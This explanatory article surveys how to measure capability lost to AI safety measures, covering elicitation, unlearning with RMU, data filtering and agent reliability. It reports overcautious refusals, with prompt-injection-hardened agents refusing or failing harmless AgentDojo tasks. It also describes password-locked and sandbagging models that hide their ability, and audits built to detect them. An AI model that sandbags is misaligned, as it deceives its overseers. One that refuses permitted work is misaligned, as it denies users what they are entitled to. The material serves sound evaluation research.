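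A base model with 3 billion parameters had scored 0.6% on MATH500, while a version fine-tuned for reasoning had scored 50.0%. After the extra training, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%, which narrowed the gap from 49.4 points to 5.8. Among a group of 7-billion-parameter models, an average advantage of 27 points almost disappeared, although one model trained on a stronger model's answers kept a clear lead. The original scores came from earlier papers, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the change.

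Wang and Heckel studied reasoning rather than safety, but comparing a safety-trained assistant with a raw model has the same weakness. An apparent gain of tens of points could hide a real loss of several points.

### When an intact ability looks lost

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers trained a model on one task and then on another. Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of the new training. Yet the researchers could recover accuracy of nearly 100% from a copy of the model saved at step 150, and 96% from the copy saved at the end. A before-and-after test at step 150 would have shown a drop of about 90 points, even though the model had lost almost none of its ability on the first task.

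With real models, the choice of method can even determine whether a test shows a loss or a gain in ability. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages using pairs of sentences that differ by one wrong word ending. In one method, they checked which sentence the model considered more probable, and in another, they asked the model which was correct. In the other two, they compared probabilities again, but put a short statement such as "This is a sentence in German" before each sentence, either in English or in the language being tested.

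The table shows how many percentage points scores fell after all the training that turned each base model into an assistant. The last column uses each model's best result from the four methods.

| Model | Probabilities alone | Asked outright | Best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.7 | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 4.7 | −0.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 9.5 | 2.1 | 6.0 |

When asked outright which of two sentences was grammatical, the base version of Llama 3 was right 54.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It gave the correct sentence the higher probability 80.9% of the time, so it had the knowledge but could barely use it to answer a question. Assistant training made it slightly better at answering, which looks like a gain in grammatical knowledge. Gemma 4's assistant version did better when asked (82.3%) than on probabilities alone (76.1%), so the probability method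 exaggerates how much grammatical knowledge it lost.

The best-of-four figures are probably closest to the true loss, but some of the difference between the base models and the assistants may come from the prompt format, because Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain text and the assistants the same text inside a chat template.

### Means of elicitation, from weakest to strongest

The simplest response to a low score is to reword the prompt. If the score recovers, the model had the ability all along, provided the new prompt did not supply it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses translation from French as an example. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. If no prompt works, the tester has learned little, because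 an untried prompt still might.

Worked examples show the model what form an answer should take, so if adding them restores the score, the format was probably the obstacle. The exception is a task with a rule so simple that the model could have learned it from the examples.

Tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, can raise scores much further. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the testing organisation METR found that on some agent tasks, better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model. But a tool can also replace a lost ability, so recovery with tools is evidence about the whole system. If a treated model can do arithmetic only with a calculator, the product still works, but the model itself may have become worse at arithmetic.

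A model that succeeds in one of several attempts still has the ability but uses it less reliably, and the extra attempts take compute. One success is not good evidence of the ability if the model can succeed by guessing. Ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time. Programming problems give better evidence because a random program almost never passes the tests.

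Fine-tuning is the strongest way to draw out an ability because it changes the model's weights. A tester might train the model on a few correct solutions to mathematics problems and then test it on different problems. If a handful of solutions restores the score, the ability was probably still there, since so few examples teach little of what the other problems require. If it takes thousands, the model may have relearned the subject.

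Whether an ability that returns only after fine-tuning counts as lost depends on whether the person using the model can train it. Someone who can only type prompts cannot use the ability, so for them it is lost. For the developer, the same result suggests that a little extra training might restore it.

### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

Researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know to test how well an elicitation method works. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary test would measure. The researchers then tried to raise the second score to match the first without using the password.

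Training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming, mathematics and explaining faults in code. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one answer letter contains much less information than a full solution. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a mediocre model wrote the solutions, the score stayed below the level reached with the password, no matter how many were used.

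Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for when a tester can grade answers but has no good examples. It recovered most of the performance on programming and code faults, but worked less well on mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Natural losses may be harder to reverse than these artificial ones. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover as models locked afterwards. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) therefore adds a second kind of test model. Both its answers and its internal representations differ when the password is missing, which the paper assumes will make the ability harder to draw out.

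*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran that year. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Prompting was unreliable, and some irrelevant prompts improved the performance of models that weren't hiding any ability.

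Training on a single correct demonstration worked much better. One of the two models, Cedar, always scored higher after training than with the password, a recovery of more than 100%. The other, Oak, had 13 points of hidden ability on a set of computer-security puzzles, but training raised its score by about 35 points, roughly 270% of the hidden amount. Either the password had not brought out everything Oak could do, or the training had taught it something new.

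### Controls that separate teaching from revealing

One control is to give the same training to a model with nothing hidden. Taylor and colleagues found that such models sometimes gained 10 points from one demonstration, so a gain of that size is weak evidence of a hidden ability. In a study of capability costs, the baseline can serve as this control. If the treated model gains 15 points and the baseline gains 5, the 10-point difference suggests that the safety measure had widened the elicitation gap.

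That inference fails if the treated model gained more because it had more to relearn. A model that never had the ability, such as one trained on filtered data, would be a useful second control. If it improves as quickly as the treated model from the same few examples, the training is probably teaching the ability rather than drawing it out.

The test questions also have to differ from the training examples in content. Taylor and colleagues included tic-tac-toe against an opponent whose play was completely predictable. After training on one successful game, most models scored close to 100% because they could repeat its moves. Wang and Heckel checked for this kind of problem by training on 250 math questions and testing on 250 others, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

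A stricter control is to train the model on bad examples, such as a weak model's answers. If the model improves, those answers are unlikely to have taught it the skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues tried this, scores rose slightly on two of four tasks. Almost any training seems to have weakened the lock a little, but good examples had a much larger effect.

Researchers can also train a model on one subject and test it on another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that recovery carried over fully between branches of mathematics and less evenly between MMLU subjects. Such transfer suggests that the model had a hidden ability but doesn't prove it. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, a model with nothing hidden gained 10 points on reasoning questions after training on one programming solution, as much as it gained from a reasoning example.

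The choice of training data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel trained copies of one model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four sources, and the copies' MATH500 scores differed by more than 16 points. Scores with Wang and Heckel's own method varied by less than one point, but the method relies on the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. When they left out the initial question with a known answer, a model taking a medical test learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

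### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 14 points means little without knowing how many points there were to recover. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2023, while studying whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which in plain terms is

performance gap recovered = (score with the method − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

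In that work, the weak score is the weaker model's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. To apply the metric to a safety measure, a researcher can use the treated model's ordinary score as the weak score and the baseline's best score as the ceiling. If these are 60 and 80, and elicitation raises the treated model's score to 74, it has recovered 14 of the 20 points, or 70%. The remaining 6 points may be ability that the model lost or ability that the elicitation method failed to draw out.

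The measured recovery depends on how well the tester elicits the baseline model's ability. Suppose the safety measure lowers the score to 60, and better elicitation raises it to 74. If the tester got 80 out of the baseline, the method appears to recover 14 of 20 lost points, or 70%, leaving 6. But if the baseline could really reach 90, the method recovered only 14 of 30 points, or 47%, and 16 remain. Poor elicitation of the baseline therefore makes both the elicitation method and the safety measure look better than they are. If the tester had got only 72 out of the baseline, the recovery would appear to be 117%.

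The measure is also unreliable when there is little to recover. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a case where the weak model scored 89.4% on HellaSwag, above the 89.1% ceiling, which makes the result meaningless. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the gap between the weak model and the ceiling was one point, so an improvement of half a point would count as 50% recovery.

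Random error matters even when the gap is larger. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a weak score of 11.4% and a ceiling of 19.6% on 500 mathematics problems. At scores near 20%, the standard error on a test of that size is about 1.8 points, or 22% of the gap. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by reporting accuracy instead of the share of the gap recovered. A paper that does report that share should also give the three scores used to calculate it.

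### Equal effort for both models

The best protection against unequal gaps is to put the same effort into eliciting both models. That means trying the same number of prompts on each, giving both the same worked examples, tools and amount of training, and then comparing their best results. This is fairer than using the same prompt for both, because Taylor and colleagues found that models respond to different prompts.

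Reporting a model's best score across several prompts can overstate its ability. Suppose a model is right half the time whatever the prompt, and a tester tries sixteen prompts, each on a fresh set of 100 questions. The best prompt will score about 59% on average, by luck. If the other model gets only one prompt, the comparison will be off by about 9 points on average. The tester should therefore choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

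Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal gaps, but a tester can still bound the true loss. If neither model has more than G points left to draw out, the two gaps differ by at most G, so the true loss is within G points of the observed loss. With an observed loss of 2 points and at most 3 points left to draw out of either model, the true change could be anything from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 5.

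## Losses in harmless knowledge close to what was removed

When a developer removes a model's knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus, the harmless knowledge most at risk is the rest of virology. Classifiers that block biology questions cause a similar loss, but they leave a record of each refusal, whereas a model that has lost part of virology gives bad answers with no such record. The total score on a general test may hardly change, because virology is a small part of it.

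### Why removal spreads

A language model stores different facts in overlapping sets of weights. A paper on making influenza more contagious and a leaflet on flu vaccination both discuss strains, hosts and mutations, so the model computes similar activations for both. Training that impairs the model's handling of the paper will tend to impair its handling of the leaflet too.

Most unlearning methods try to limit the damage by training on both a forget set, which has examples of the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which has examples of what the model should keep. Training changes how the model processes the forget set while trying to preserve how it processes the retain set. But a paper about a dangerous virus also explains a good deal of ordinary biology, and no retain set covers everything a model knows, so a topic that resembles the forget set and is missing from the retain set has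 little protection.

### How RMU works and what it damaged

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented RMU and a test of hazardous knowledge, WMDP, which has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Questions about actual weapons would have helped attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, borders on it or forms part of it. The team therefore meant to remove some neighbouring knowledge. For example, they included research on viral vectors, which helps with gene therapy, because they thought wide public access to it would bring little benefit and could do harm.

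RMU works in four steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose one layer, and pick a random direction for that layer's activations.
2. Run a passage from the forget set through the model being trained, and push its activations towards a large vector in that direction.
3. Run a passage from the retain set through both models, and penalise any difference between their activations.
4. Adjust the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it, and repeat for a few hundred batches of text.

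The quantity that training reduces is

loss = ‖new activations on forget text − c × u‖² + α × ‖new activations on retain text − original activations on retain text‖²

where u is the random direction, c sets how large the activations should become, and α sets how strongly the retain set counts. For Zephyr, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200.

An earlier version of RMU pushed the activations towards those of a novice, which the team calculated from prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism". They then found that the direction made no difference, and that the method worked by making the activations larger. In effect, RMU trains a few early layers to disrupt the model's processing of any text that looks like the forget set, rather than finding and deleting dangerous facts, so it is likely to disrupt similar harmless text too.

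Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. The table shows MMLU scores in percent before and after RMU, for the whole test and four related subjects.

| Model | All of MMLU | Virology | Computer security | College biology | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
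| Zephyr (7B) | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 50.0 → 49.0 |
| Yi (34B) | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

After RMU, Zephyr's and Yi's virology scores were about what guessing would produce. The virology scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 166, so Zephyr must have given a net 44 fewer correct answers there. It gave another 20 fewer in computer security, if that subject has 100 questions. These two subjects make up about 2% of MMLU but account for nearly half of Zephyr's overall loss of roughly 140 correct answers. The drops in college biology are small enough to be due to chance. Zephyr's score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8%.

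Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU "unlearns too much" and blamed the retain set. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which provides little information about which parts of biology to keep. They had also collected harmless biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. Text similar to the forget set would best protect harmless virology, but it could also teach the removed knowledge back.

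They offer one piece of evidence that RMU spares harmless biology. Yi's activations on those unused biology papers stayed close to their normal size. But the team had excluded any paper containing keywords from the hazardous topics, so the collection probably contained little virology. Yi's virology score fell to the level of guessing.

RMU was the most precise of the four unlearning methods tested on Zephyr. The other three did much more damage to general knowledge, cutting MMLU scores by 7 to 17 points, and removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

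The team released its unused biology papers, along with harmless passages about computing from GitHub, so that later researchers could build better retain sets. More than two years later, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes a new unlearning method and still uses Wikitext. It compares its method with RMU using one MMLU score per model, which could hide a collapse in virology performance.

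### Questions built from the removed text

Ko and colleagues looked for this damage with open-ended questions. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, provided the answer is not in the forget set.

Ko and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr, using the model that Li and colleagues had released, and three other methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Those three methods used the same forget set of 50 harmful answers on topics such as drugs and weapons. LLMU trains the model to make those answers less likely and to respond to the harmful requests with irrelevant text. GAKL also makes the harmful answers less likely, but penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set. NPOGD treats the harmful answers as the rejected answers in a preference comparison, and also trains on the retain set. For each of these three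 methods, Ko and colleagues stopped training once the model no longer gave harmful answers on the forget set.

A language model wrote the adjacent questions by picking out terms from each text in the forget set and asking something harmless about each one. For example, a passage about poisoning led to a question about how drug makers use sugar-coated pills. For RMU, the team took 200 passages from the biology papers and generated five questions from each. The team told the model to pick terms on the boundary between general biology and expert virology, so the results apply to that boundary and not to biology as a whole.

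GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. This left 161 of 200 questions for the first three methods but only 105 of 1,000 for RMU, whose forget set consists of research papers full of ordinary biology. The filter keeps intended losses out of the count, but it also excludes many unintended ones. If a paper in the forget set defines COVID-19, a question about what COVID-19 is cannot count as a knowledge hole, even if the model now answers it with nonsense, which is a loss to the user.

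GPT-4o mini also graded the answers from 1 to 10. The lowest grade usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish. The table includes results for a second set of questions, found by searching for failures.

| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Adjacent questions, mean grade | Adjacent, lowest grade after unlearning | Searched, lowest grade after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 |
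| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 |

Before unlearning, none of the 105 adjacent answers received the lowest grade. After RMU, 48 did, while the MMLU score fell by 1.1 points. With so few questions, the true rate for questions of this kind could be between about 36% and 55%, and even 36% would be a serious loss. The RMU row is not directly comparable with the others because the model, forget set and questions were all different.

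RMU lowered the scores of the model's answers on adjacent topics from 4.85 to 2.96 for accuracy and from 4.83 to 2.89 for fluency, on a scale of 1 to 5. When asked how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology, the model produced a string of disconnected words, so a user would at least see that something was wrong. One might expect such output from a method that adds so much noise to the activations.

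### The search for failures

The 98.7% in the table is the top of the range that Ko and colleagues give in their abstract. It comes from an adaptive search in which a separate language model, Llama 2 7B, receives a seed question and writes a new one. The unlearned model answers the new question, and GPT-4o mini assigns a reward of 0 if the question is invalid, 10 if it is valid and the answer is gibberish, and something in between for other answers. Reinforcement learning trains the question-writing model to increase its reward. Extra terms in the reward favour questions that differ from earlier ones, which makes the model less likely to repeat one successful question.

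The team kept only the questions that had earned the full 10, which left 1,627 for RMU. Removing invalid questions and those that overlapped with the forget set left 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75. The unlearned model then failed 74 of them.

All 75 questions were selected because the model had already failed them, so the 98.7% does not measure how common such failures are. Dividing the failures by all the questions the search tried would not give a fair rate either, because training made the writer increasingly good at finding failures. The adjacent questions do not have this problem, because the team wrote and filtered them without looking at the unlearned models' answers, so 45.7% is the figure to quote for RMU.

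The search does prove that the holes exist and that the failures repeat. The original models averaged between 5.9 and 7.7 on the same questions, so the questions could be answered. For RMU, the search found failures only on viruses, vaccines and disease surveillance, but for the other three methods it found them in everyday subjects. When asked how to recognise an edible mushroom, the model treated with GAKL repeated the word "here". The model treated with NPOGD began to explain the best way to lose weight and got stuck on "1. 1. 1."

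### How much depends on the judge and the run

A model that grades other models can make mistakes, but gibberish is easier to recognise than a subtle error. Ko and colleagues checked the grading for one method, LLMU. They repeated the unlearning with three random seeds, updating all the weights instead of a small added set, and had three OpenAI models grade the answers. These judges gave the lowest grade to 24%, 22% and 21% of the adjacent answers, so the choice of judge made little difference.

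The choice of run mattered much more. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the average adjacent grade fell from 7.33 to 5.24 after LLMU, with a standard deviation of 2.05 across runs. Ko and colleagues report a p-value of 0.016, which matches a calculation that treats nine sets of answers as independent, although only three unlearned models produced them, three sets each. If most of the variation is between models, a test with three data points would give a p-value above 0.2. The fall is probably real, given the results for the other methods, but it is hard to predict how much damage any one run of LLMU will do.

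The damage also depends on when training stops. After 600 steps of the original LLMU training, the model still gave harmful answers 4% of the time, and only 0.6% of its adjacent answers received the lowest grade. By step 740 it gave no harmful answers, but 38.5% of its adjacent answers received the lowest grade. Most of the adjacent damage therefore occurred while training was removing the last few harmful answers. A developer willing to stop at 4% and catch the rest with a classifier might avoid much of it. However, the search could still find holes at step 600, so the earlier model was also damaged.

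### Attempts at repair

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions it had failed. Ordinary training on good answers raised the average adjacent grade from 3.5 to 7.5, but the model again gave harmful answers 10% of the time. A second version, which penalised the difference between two models' predictions on those questions, raised the grade to 7.2, but the model again gave harmful answers 90% of the time.

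The training questions in both repairs were harmless, so they probably did not teach the model its harmful answers. The unlearning must have hidden most of the harmful knowledge without removing it, and the same may be true of the adjacent knowledge. The higher grades on adjacent questions cannot confirm this, because the team tested the model on the same questions they had trained it on.

They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the share of adjacent answers with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%. A fresh search after each round found new questions, and the model failed 87% to 95% of them.

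Ko and colleagues conclude that repairing some holes opens others. The fresh searches are weak evidence for this, because a search designed to find failures would find some whether or not the repair caused them. To show that a hole was new, they would have to ask the previous round's model the same question. The jump to 65.2% is better evidence that something got worse, but three rounds are too few to distinguish an effect of the repair from the large differences between runs.

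### Damage that follows the wording

The failed requests about weight loss and mushrooms resemble harmful requests in form, though they have nothing to do with drugs or weapons. Both kinds ask for the best way to do something, and both are answered in numbered steps. Unlearning may damage a model's ability to give answers in that form, along with its knowledge of the harmful content.

In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), You, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested this on models that take images as well as text. They took answers from the forget set, removed the harmful content and kept the wording patterns, such as "To do this, follow these steps" or "fill A with B". They then used these patterns to write 800 prompts for harmless tasks such as planning an event. The prompts share wording with the removed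 answers but not subject matter, and the team did not pick out prompts that the models failed.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered and the average grade, from 1 to 10, that GPT-4o gave the model's answers to the harmless prompts. PO trains the model to say it doesn't know. KL-Min and NPO are closely related to GAKL and NPOGD. SPAR is the team's method.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: harmful requests answered | LLaVA: harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: harmful requests answered | Qwen: harmless prompts |
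|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 7.17 | 17.0% | 7.19 |
| KL-Min | 60.3% | 2.85 | 24.8% | 7.13 |
| NPO | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.02 |
| PO | 5.4% | 3.96 | 5.6% | 2.67 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 1.47 | 0.0% | 1.19 |
| SPAR | 0.0% | 7.07 | 80.3% | 7.16 |

The paper claims that models treated with any of the four existing methods forget well, keep their general abilities and still fail the harmless prompts. Its results support this fairly well for RMU and PO, but not for KL-Min or NPO. KL-Min barely reduced harmful answers in LLaVA and increased them in Qwen. NPO scored zero on all three general tests of image understanding, so it had destroyed the model, which any benchmark would have shown. RMU stopped all harmful answers in LLaVA and roughly kept the model's scores on two of the three general tests, but the answers to the harmless prompts were nearly worthless. PO got a low grade on those prompts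 partly because it refused about a third of them.

SPAR is meant to separate form from content. It filters the strongest shared patterns out of the activations before applying the forget loss, and it trains the model on the harmful answers with the content words masked. This worked on LLaVA, but it made Qwen far more willing to answer harmful requests. The team attributes this to Qwen's smaller hidden layers and to the filter treating refusals as a general pattern to protect. A developer would need to test the method on each new model before relying on it.

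### Neighbour questions fixed in advance

Adaptive search finds damage that nobody thought to look for, but comparing methods requires asking every model the same questions. Some unlearning benchmarks include such questions. According to Ko and colleagues, RWKU, a 2024 benchmark for removing real-world knowledge, examines how forgetting affects neighbouring knowledge.

Li and colleagues also built a smaller version from MMLU that pairs each subject to remove with related subjects to keep. A model should keep mathematics after unlearning physics, jurisprudence after unlearning law, and econometrics after unlearning economics. When they removed physics with RMU, the mathematics scores changed only slightly. That is a better result than for virology, but the team had chosen subjects that are relatively separate from the rest of MMLU.

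The result therefore depends heavily on how close the tested subjects are to the removed one. A fixed set of questions is most informative when it covers several distances, such as viral genetics, general microbiology and plant biology for a model that has unlearned dangerous viruses. A researcher could then see how quickly the damage fades with distance. Ko and colleagues' filter makes this harder because it removes many of the closest questions.

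### Whether filtering the training data does less damage

Data filtering should in principle do less damage to neighbouring knowledge. It never trains the model to suppress anything, so the model learns normally from the remaining text. A neighbouring subject suffers only if the filter removes documents about it or if understanding it depends on the missing knowledge.

How many harmless documents on nearby topics are lost depends on the filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to exclude dual-use biology. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". It flagged 9.36% of documents in the last stage of training. A second filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from general biology,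 which rejected 4.96% of all documents. If the classifier was right, nearly half of the documents flagged by the word list were harmless. Vocabulary shared by hazardous and harmless texts causes filters to remove harmless documents, much as it causes unlearning to remove harmless knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in "unrelated capabilities" from either version. This is encouraging about the model as a whole, but it does not show what happened to the model's knowledge of virology. They also trained the unfiltered baseline only until it scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. A baseline with modest knowledge of a subject has less to lose, so damage is harder to detect.

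Two experiments on smaller models measured losses in neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's token filter for medicine only slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology. Shilov and colleagues' weak filter did little harm to the model's knowledge of subjects close to biology, but their strict filter, which also removed articles on those subjects, did far more.

A precise filter probably does less damage to neighbouring knowledge than RMU does, but a coarse filter can remove that knowledge entirely. The evidence is indirect because the experiments removed different knowledge from different models and measured the effect on neighbouring knowledge in different ways. A direct test would use filtering and RMU to remove the same knowledge from the same model, to the same degree, and then ask both versions the same questions about neighbouring knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have released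 models, with and without filtering and later safeguards, that would make part of this test possible. Those models have not been trained as assistants, so multiple-choice questions would suit them better than Ko and colleagues' open-ended ones.

The two kinds of loss may also look different to a user. RMU's failures tend to be gibberish, while a filtered model can be fluent and wrong, like the one that mistook bone cysts for bacteria. The losses also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text restored the scores RMU had lowered. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, though they could still use such information when it was in the prompt. If a filter has removed useful virology along with dangerous material, a little extra training may not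 bring it back.

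## Losses in long tasks carried out by AI agents

A safety measure can make a model very slightly less reliable, which hardly shows in any one answer but matters a great deal for AI agents. In an agent, the model chooses an action (such as opening a file or sending a message), software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. A long task can take hundreds of these steps, and one mistake can spoil everything after it.

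### How small losses compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, so the agent has even odds of finishing a task of length

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Reliability per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.8% | 346 | 37% |
| 99.0% | 69 | 0.7% |

When an agent's accuracy per step falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, the length of task it can manage halves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step matter more than they appear to, and the same reasoning applies to small losses. Such losses are also hard to detect by scoring individual steps. To notice this drop four times out of five, a tester would have to score about 23,500 separate steps from each of the two models being compared.

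False alarms compound in the same way. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of steps would interrupt about 39% of 500-step runs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ refused 0.05% of production traffic, which is negligible for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day. If each agent step were one request and refusals occurred at random, that rate would interrupt 22% of 500-step runs.

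However, refusals tend to cluster in particular tasks. A classifier that screens for biology may flag every step of a biology task and none of an accounting task. If 0.1% of steps are flagged but the flags come in batches of 50, only about 1% of 500-step runs are affected. Those runs are much harder to recover, because retrying a flagged step will probably trigger the classifier again.

The same false-alarm rate also holds back a reliable agent more than an unreliable one, because it adds to the agent's own failure rate at each step. If a safeguard raised false alarms on 0.1% of steps and each one ended the task, an agent that previously had a 50% chance of finishing a 100-step task would have that chance only on tasks of 87 steps, a loss of 13%. For an agent that previously had a 50% chance at 5,000 steps, the length would fall to 609, a loss of 88%. A safeguard that had little effect when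 agents were unreliable can therefore become the main limit on them as they improve, even if nobody changes it.

### What happens when errors are not final

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors, it can complete tasks about ten times as long, and with 99.9% reliability per step it has even odds of finishing a task of roughly 6,900 steps. A safety measure that reduced the repair rate from 90% to 80% would halve that length without causing more errors, so tests of individual steps would not show the loss.

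*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* derives its formula from both assumptions, but its experiments found that models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task and that models may correct their mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers read a sample of transcripts and concluded that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

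That paper measures an agent by its time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, the horizon is a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with an 8-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes.

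A constant failure rate fit the data only loosely. With a constant rate, the task length an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third of the length it completes half the time, but METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Ord also noticed that people's success fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would predict, perhaps because they were better at correcting earlier mistakes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that by 2026 Ord had changed his mind about AI agents and concluded that their failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

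Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot settle this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour for half of all tasks and 16 hours for the other half. The agent would then complete 36% of 8-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, that result would imply 13% success on 16-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate would therefore appear to fall even though it never changes within a task.

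Running each task several times gives more information because it shows how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. When Zhao did this with METR's data, the results for five leading models in the older release were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and human time may be a poor measure of difficulty. Until these questions are settled, a loss measured on ten-step tasks is a poor basis for predicting the loss on 500-step tasks.

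### Agents trained to resist prompt injection

The most direct measurements of capability loss in agents come from tests of defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested three such defences, all of which change the model's weights. StruQ trains the model to treat marked-off instructions differently from data. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that resists the attack. Meta SecAlign, Meta's version, adds a separate message type for untrusted text.

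The tests used the 97 harmless tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles files, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. Each agent had at most ten steps. When a model refused or produced an action the software could not read, the software prompted it to try again, which used up a step. The table shows percentages of the 97 tasks.

| Model and defence | First action valid | Refused at first step | Unreadable first action | Completed |
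|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, none | 96.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, StruQ | 22.7 | 8.2 | 69.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 97.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7 | 5.2 | 71.1 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With StruQ or SecAlign, the models failed the first step on 46–77% of tasks, compared with about 3% without a defence. These failures happened before the models had read any tool output, so nothing resembling an attack could have caused them. In one example, a model with file tools was asked for a quarterly report and replied that it could not interact with file systems.

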